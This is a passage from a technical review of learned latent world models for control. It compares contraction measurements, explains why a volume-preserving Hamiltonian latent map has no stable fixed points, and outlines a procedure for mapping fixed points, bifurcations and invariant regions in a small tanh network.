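Toso and colleagues add a training loss that requires the model to reconstruct the actions taken between two latent states. In a simulated task of balancing a pole on a cart, a controller based on a linear approximation of the latent model at zero action succeeded in none of ten trials without this loss and in all ten with it. Two planners that search over action sequences succeeded in at least nine of ten trials even without the loss, so the models trained without it still contained useful information about the pole.

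### Measured expansion and contraction

In *Multi-Horizon Consistency as Geometry*, Bhand and Joshi (2026) tested whether latent models bring states together. They ran pairs of latent states for 20 steps with the same actions and divided the final distance by the initial one. The 95th percentile of this ratio was about 3 in models of a cart with a pole and 2.51 in models of a pendulum. In the pendulum models, it fell to 1.74 when they trained the models to agree with the data over several steps. Some pairs moved apart, so these models don't contract in the ordinary distance, although they might in a weighted norm. A ratio below 1 wouldn't have proved contraction, because the test covers only sampled pairs and actions.

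Constraining part of a model doesn't guarantee that the whole model is contractive either. *Beyond One-Step Accuracy* (2026) keeps the norm of one matrix in the model's transition below 1 but notes that this doesn't make the model's rollouts globally contractive.

*LeHami* (Yalovetzky, Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) reports what seems to be the opposite problem. In tests on five simulated mechanical systems, ordinary predictors brought rollouts too close together. After 30 steps of a pendulum without friction, the distance between rollouts was 0.81 times the true distance for a simple feedforward network and 0.86 times for a transformer. The two results are compatible because Yalovetzky and colleagues compare the distance between rollouts with the true distance, while Bhand and Joshi compare it with the starting distance. If the distance between two real pendulums triples and a model only doubles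 it, the model expands by Bhand and Joshi's measure and contracts by Yalovetzky and colleagues' measure.

### A model without stable fixed points

LeHami itself uses a latent map that cannot contract every direction at once. It splits the latent state into a position-like part s and a momentum-like part v. With the action u constant within a step of length Δ, and leaving out a constant rescaling, the update is

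v½ = v − (Δ/2)∇V(s, u)

s′ = s + Δ∇T(v½)

v′ = v½ − (Δ/2)∇V(s′, u)

where V and T are learned functions. Each line shifts one part of the state by an amount that depends only on the other part. Such a shift can stretch or shear a region but can't change its volume. The full step therefore preserves volume for any weights and any action sequence.

This rules out asymptotically stable fixed points. If one existed, every state in some small ball around it would converge to it. After enough steps the whole ball would fit inside a smaller one, so its volume would have shrunk, which is impossible.

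The same argument rules out any bounded region that an action maps strictly into its own interior. The contraction theorem and the box method depend on finding such regions, or regions close to them, so they are of little use for LeHami. *UWM-JEPA* (2026) has a similar property. It assigns each of five discrete actions a unitary matrix, the complex counterpart of a rotation, which preserves the distance between any two latent states.

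LeHami's fixed points can still move and disappear as the action changes. The second line of the update leaves s unchanged only if ∇T(v½) = 0, and the other two lines then require ∇V(s, u) = 0. An analyst can therefore track the fixed points by finding where the slope of V is zero. For a real pendulum with a constant torque u, in suitable units, V = −cos s − us, and the fixed points satisfy sin s = u. When |u| is below 1, each full turn contains one fixed point around which the pendulum can swing and one unstable fixed point. The two merge at |u| = 1 and disappear when |u| is larger.

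Volume preservation doesn't make the predictions accurate. Yalovetzky and colleagues found that LeHami predicted positions better than the two ordinary predictors at long horizons in four of their five systems, when all three used the same encoder. For two bodies in orbit, however, its position error was 0.421, compared with 0.148 for the feedforward network. LeHami also cannot model strong friction, which makes different states of the real system converge.

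### Which actions the studies tested

| Study | Actions |
|---|---|
| Berger and colleagues | chosen by the trained policy |
| Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider | recorded sequences of random actions |
| Francisco and colleagues | the same given sequences for each method |
| Bhand and Joshi | mainly random sequences, also zero and recorded actions |
| Toso and colleagues | zero action for the equilibrium, then feedback control |
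| Yalovetzky and colleagues | every sequence in the proof, random or no torques in the pendulum tests |

None of these studies holds the action constant at each of several values and tracks how the fixed points change between them. Non-exhaustive searches of the preprint literature up to October 2026 found no study that does this for a trained world model. The closest match is *A neural-astrocyte architecture implements a hybrid automaton for evidence accumulation* (2026), which treats the action and reward signals of a decision-making network as bifurcation parameters, holding them constant and examining where the network's state settles. However, that network is an agent, not a world model.

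### A procedure for a small model

The methods can be combined for a model with a few hidden units. An example is the network x′ = tanh(1.75x + 0.1z + u), where z = 1 and z = −1 have the same probabilities as before.

1. **Fix the action limits.** Write down the admissible actions, any rules about their order or rate of change, and the values the latent can take. In the example, u may take any value between −0.25 and 0.25 at each step, and z may be 1 or −1. This step establishes what the later results cover.

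2. **Map the branches.** Replace the latent with its mean, search for fixed points at several constant actions, and follow each branch past the action limits. In the example, there are two stable fixed points and an unstable one for every allowed action, and the folds are at u ≈ ±0.449. This step establishes where constant actions can lead in the mean version. It doesn't prove that the list is complete, and the folds don't give a safe limit for the sampled model. At u = −0.3, a state at 0.924 crosses zero if z is −1 for 17 steps in a row, although the probability of such a run is below 10⁻¹⁸.

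3. **Test alternations.** Treat each short action pattern as a single map and search for its fixed points. Then search for action sequences that move the state from one attractor's basin to another. Any attractor or switch that turns up is real if a more precise calculation confirms it, and one switch is enough to disprove a claim that the model never leaves a region. Finding none proves nothing about longer or untested sequences.

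4. **Seek invariant regions.** Divide the state space into boxes and bound the next state over all admissible actions and latent values. In the example, u and 0.1z together stay between −0.35 and 0.35, so the five boxes used earlier for the one-unit network are enough. They prove that a state above 0.6 stays above 0.6 for every admissible action sequence and every sample. The mean version also contracts the interval from 0.727 to 0.967 by a factor of at most 0.85 per step, so each action sequence has exactly one stable response there. The sampled model stays in the same interval, but two rollouts with the same actions need not converge, because they can draw different latents.
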